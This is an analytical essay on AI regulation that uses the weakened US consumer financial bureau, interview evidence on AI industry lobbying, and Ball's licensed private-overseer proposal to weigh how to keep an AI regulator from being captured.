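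Those protections have weakened. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. In July 2025 Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. The cut was part of a budget law, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, so the 60-vote hurdle did not apply. Earlier that year Congress had also used a simple majority to cancel a rule that let the bureau supervise the largest payment apps, including those of technology companies.

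The executive branch went much further. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had historically started 8 to 56 enforcement cases a year, but had started only one under its new priorities. Almost 40% of its staff retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026.

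Courts have prevented some of the damage. In June 2026 an appeals court stopped the administration from immediately cutting about two-thirds of the bureau's workforce, after an earlier plan to cut up to 90% (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). In September a federal judge ruled that the attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, as two other judges had already done (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). But judges generally let an agency decide which cases to bring, so the bureau can keep its offices, staff and money and still do very little.

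A commission with several members is no longer safer from a president than a single director. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 91-year-old precedent, ruling 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026) notes an exception for Federal Reserve governors, but a new AI commission probably couldn't count on the same treatment.

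This is an imperfect test of Callander's proposal, because he wants the agency to exist before the industry is strong. A bureau founded in 2000 would have been early enough to catch the worst mortgage lending, but banks had already been powerful for generations. An AI agency founded now would face a much younger industry.

The case is also only partly about industry power. Banks fought the bureau, and their opposition helped defeat its $8 cap on credit-card late fees in court, according to Law360's *CFPB Eyes Credit-Card Late Fees For Possible Rulemaking*. Trump's nominee for director, Brian Johnson, is a former executive at Capital One, a large card issuer, though he was also the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term (Heltman (2026), in *CFPB director nomination hearing*). But the deepest cuts came from an administration that dislikes this kind of regulation, and the bureau told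 GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and respect the legal limits on its authority. Callander's safeguards are meant to protect the agency from legislators, and he doesn't discuss what happens if the president wants the agency to stop.

Even so, the bureau did its job for more than 13 years, which is a long time in AI. An agency that lasted half as long could still learn a great deal about AI and set rules while the industry was young.

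However, the bureau has said it will stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, and consumer advocates warn that this will make patterns of misconduct harder to see (Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*). It also left many of GAO's questions about its supervision unanswered.

Wolak (2026), in *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure*, reported that some states were filling the gap by expanding enforcement while the CFPB waited for a permanent director. They could do this only because they had their own powers, which is a reason to be wary of giving a single agency sole authority over AI. Legislators could have one agency write the rules, to prevent venue shopping, and let the states help enforce them. A federal law that stopped states from regulating frontier labs would remove that safeguard.

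### How companies influence officials

An agency can also go wrong without dismissals or budget cuts. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to find out how companies influence American policy. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations. Nobody they approached worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

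| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it as important | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Presenting regulation as a way to lose to China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Paying for laboratories and computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding facts about training data |
| Status | 7 | Treating company engineers as the only real experts |
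| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

The sample was small and not random, so the counts show which channels these experts noticed but not how much each one changes policy. The counts are also dated, because the AI super PACs didn't exist yet when experts named donations and gifts as an important channel in only four interviews.

Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024. They worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews covered the more familiar fear that large companies want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals, and one expert dismissed it, saying that the billion-dollar cost of a training run already keeps them out. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes this fear more seriously. It argues that established labs can ally with sincere safety campaigners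 to get rules that their rivals can't afford to follow.

A fixed term or a 60-vote hurdle offers little protection against most of the channels in the table, because those channels affect what officials know and believe. For example, a regulator who can't be fired may still have learned everything they know about AI from the companies that sell it.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have more statistics than anyone else. An agency with its own engineers could answer them, but many of those engineers would come from the labs or might hope to work there later. Another interviewee expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Wei and colleagues recommend stricter limits on moves between government and AI companies, along with independent funding for researchers and auditors, so that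 fewer of the people who advise governments depend on the industry.

### Would private overseers do better?

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) opposes a central government regulator partly because so many other groups would want to control it. AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, all among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A single regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that make AI less useful, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check its work. Callander fears that the AI industry will be too strong, while Ball also fears its opponents. Ball thinks legislators should settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency.

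Ball's other objections are practical. Government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress often underfunds them. The office that enforces export controls on AI chips, for example, still used outdated computer systems despite support from both parties. Labs would also hesitate to share commercial secrets with an agency that might use them in an investigation.

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private overseers, which would compete for the labs' business. Each overseer would publish safety standards and audit its member labs every year. Joining one would be voluntary, and it would protect a lab from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. A lab that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose this protection.

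Competing overseers might attract labs by being lenient. To prevent this, the commission could revoke an overseer's licence, and every lab that overseer had certified would then lose its protection. Suppose a strict overseer would cost a lab $30 million a year and a lenient one $10 million, but the lenient one has a 5% chance each year of losing its licence because of another lab's accident. Choosing the strict overseer pays only if losing protection would cost the lab more than $400 million.

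The commission would also have to be willing to carry out its threat to revoke an overseer's licence. Doing so punishes careful labs along with careless ones, so they would all have a reason to lobby against it. The more labs choose the same lenient overseer, the harder that overseer will be to shut down. A president who wanted to protect those labs could also probably dismiss any commissioners whom the president had appointed, so the proposal has the same problem that has hurt the consumer bureau.

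AI companies could also capture their overseers. Experts told Wei and colleagues that AI auditors may not be independent enough, and that companies have the staff and money to dominate the private bodies that write technical standards. The R Street Institute argues that competition lowers this risk, because an overseer that vouched for unsafe models would lose its credibility and then its customers. It cites credit-rating agencies as private firms that already do such work. But before the 2008 crisis, those agencies gave their highest ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. The banks selling the investments paid for the ratings and could go to another agency if they didn't like the result, so competition probably made the ratings worse.

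Ball admits that keeping overseers independent is a key challenge, since many of the experts they need would come from the labs. He suggests making those experts sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent lab employees off the overseers' boards and capping the proportion of staff from the industry. Even with imperfect safeguards, licensed overseers would improve on the White House Accord, under which labs hire whichever auditor they like.

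But labs would get a lot in return. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, so protecting labs from some lawsuits would remove one way to learn what the labs know. Ball would answer that hardly any such cases reach trial, and that a good overseer would learn more from a yearly audit.

### Separating the money from the popularity

Callander's other remedy would let AI companies grow rich as long as they aren't also large employers with a message the public likes. Regulators could require separate companies for different parts of the business. Callander doesn't say which companies to split, but he adds that the industry will divide differently depending on whether rules apply to models or to the applications that use them.

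A lab might both train a model and sell a chatbot. If a law made it give up the chatbot, the lab would keep the valuable model and its investors' money, while another company would have the loyal users. Any harm to customers would depend on how much chatbot companies compete.

Suppose 100 million people might pay for a chatbot, and each extra dollar on the monthly price loses a million of them. This example leaves out running costs for simplicity.

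| Structure | Monthly price | Customers | Model company's profit | Chatbot companies' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company does both | $50 | 50 million | $2.5 billion in total | Included in the total |
| One model company, one chatbot company | $75 | 25 million | $1.25 billion | $625 million |
| One model company, many competing chatbot companies | $50 | 50 million | $2.5 billion | Almost nothing |

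If there is only one chatbot company, it and its supplier each add a mark-up, which economists call double marginalisation, and half the customers stop using the product. Having fewer users would also slow learning about harms. If many chatbot companies compete, customers pay no more than before and the money stays separate from the users, as Callander wants.

But companies with different owners can still want the same things. An expensive rule for models would raise costs for every company that depends on them, including small businesses in every constituency. A model company with few employees and a poor reputation could let those businesses speak for it. Separation might therefore give the industry the jobs and the sympathetic message it has so far lacked. Separation would also do little about political hold-up, because users would oppose a rule that made their chatbot much worse, no matter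 who owned the chatbot.

Separation does more to limit companies' political power where their interests conflict. Anthropic has publicly supported export controls on advanced chips, while Nvidia opposes the controls because it sells the chips. Model companies and application companies could similarly divide over who is responsible for harm. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that companies would get duties shifted from model developers to the businesses that use their models. If a hospital's AI assistant gives dangerous advice, the company that built the assistant and the lab that trained the model each have a reason to blame the other.

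Several interviewees had seen companies push for rules on particular uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose models. Rules on uses would apply to many ordinary businesses, so regulation would gain many more opponents that provide local jobs. Rules on models would apply to a few companies, which are rich and can organise easily but did poorly with voters in 2026. This is a political argument for regulating models, and Ball adds a practical one. If people used a model to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one separately, while the model's developer might have been able to prevent most of them.

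### Could anyone still split the industry?

Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud computing business, trains frontier models and puts them into its search engine and phones. Other companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, have similar links without owning every part, since they sell computing power to frontier labs and own shares in them. A law that separated only models from applications would leave those links in place, and cutting all of them would require undoing contracts worth many billions of dollars.

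Integration also has benefits. Engineers who design chips and models together can fit each to the other, and a lab that runs its own chatbot can see where the model fails and fix it. Callander accepts that a blanket attack on market power would destroy innovation, and wants to change only the features that turn market power into political power. But a chatbot is one of those features, and labs also use it to learn from their users, so regulators couldn't remove the political advantage without also removing some of the commercial one.

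Companies with these advantages still compete hard. The R Street Institute cites research finding that five or six companies have taken turns leading the technology and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Separation would risk some of this competition for a political benefit that nobody has measured.

Separation also gets harder with time. The US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search in 2020. In 2025 a judge refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had become a new source of competition. A separation law that covered AI from early on would avoid such a long court case, but legislators would have to pass it before they knew which parts of the industry mattered.

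If a separation rule did pass, it might last. In 1933 Congress separated ordinary banks from investment banks, and although regulators gradually loosened the rule, Congress didn't repeal its main part until 1999. Such a rule may be harder to undermine quietly than an agency, because companies notice when a rival breaks it, whereas an agency can stop bringing cases. One banking law is weak evidence, though, and the banks did eventually prevail.

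### Would a divided industry reveal more?

Callander hopes that rivals in a divided industry will reveal what they know as they lobby against one another. But in his earlier model with Li, competition can reduce what a regulator learns. That result should hold when nobody can check what companies say and every challenger wants approval for its own product.

Callander's hope is more realistic when companies have evidence against a rival that others can check, as Armstrong did in the FM radio case. Suppose two labs each have an even chance of selling a model with a dangerous flaw. A lab with a sound model proves to the regulator that its rival's model is flawed, but a lab with the same flaw stays quiet. If the flaws are independent, at least one model is flawed 75% of the time and exactly one is flawed 50% of the time, so the regulator learns of the danger in two-thirds of the cases where a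 flaw exists. With five labs, that share rises to 97%. In this example, more competition gives the regulator more information, the opposite of the earlier result.

The advantage of rivalry disappears if similar training has given all the labs the same flaw, because then none of them has a reason to speak up about it. Rivalry is therefore more useful for exposing one company's carelessness than for exposing risks that come from how the whole industry builds AI.

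Political division among AI companies doesn't guarantee useful evidence. Rival AI super PACs ran advertisements that told voters almost nothing about the technology. Division could still help by making it harder for companies to present their wishes as the view of the whole industry. One expert told Wei and colleagues that apparent industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it.

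Separating models from applications might also produce information that competition between labs doesn't. A company that builds a medical assistant on another company's model sees the model's mistakes every day. If it is legally responsible for them, it has a reason to complain to the regulator and records to support the complaint. But it might keep quiet if the lab could retaliate by cutting off its access. It would speak more freely if it could easily switch to another lab's model, so competition between labs would help the regulator even if the labs revealed nothing.
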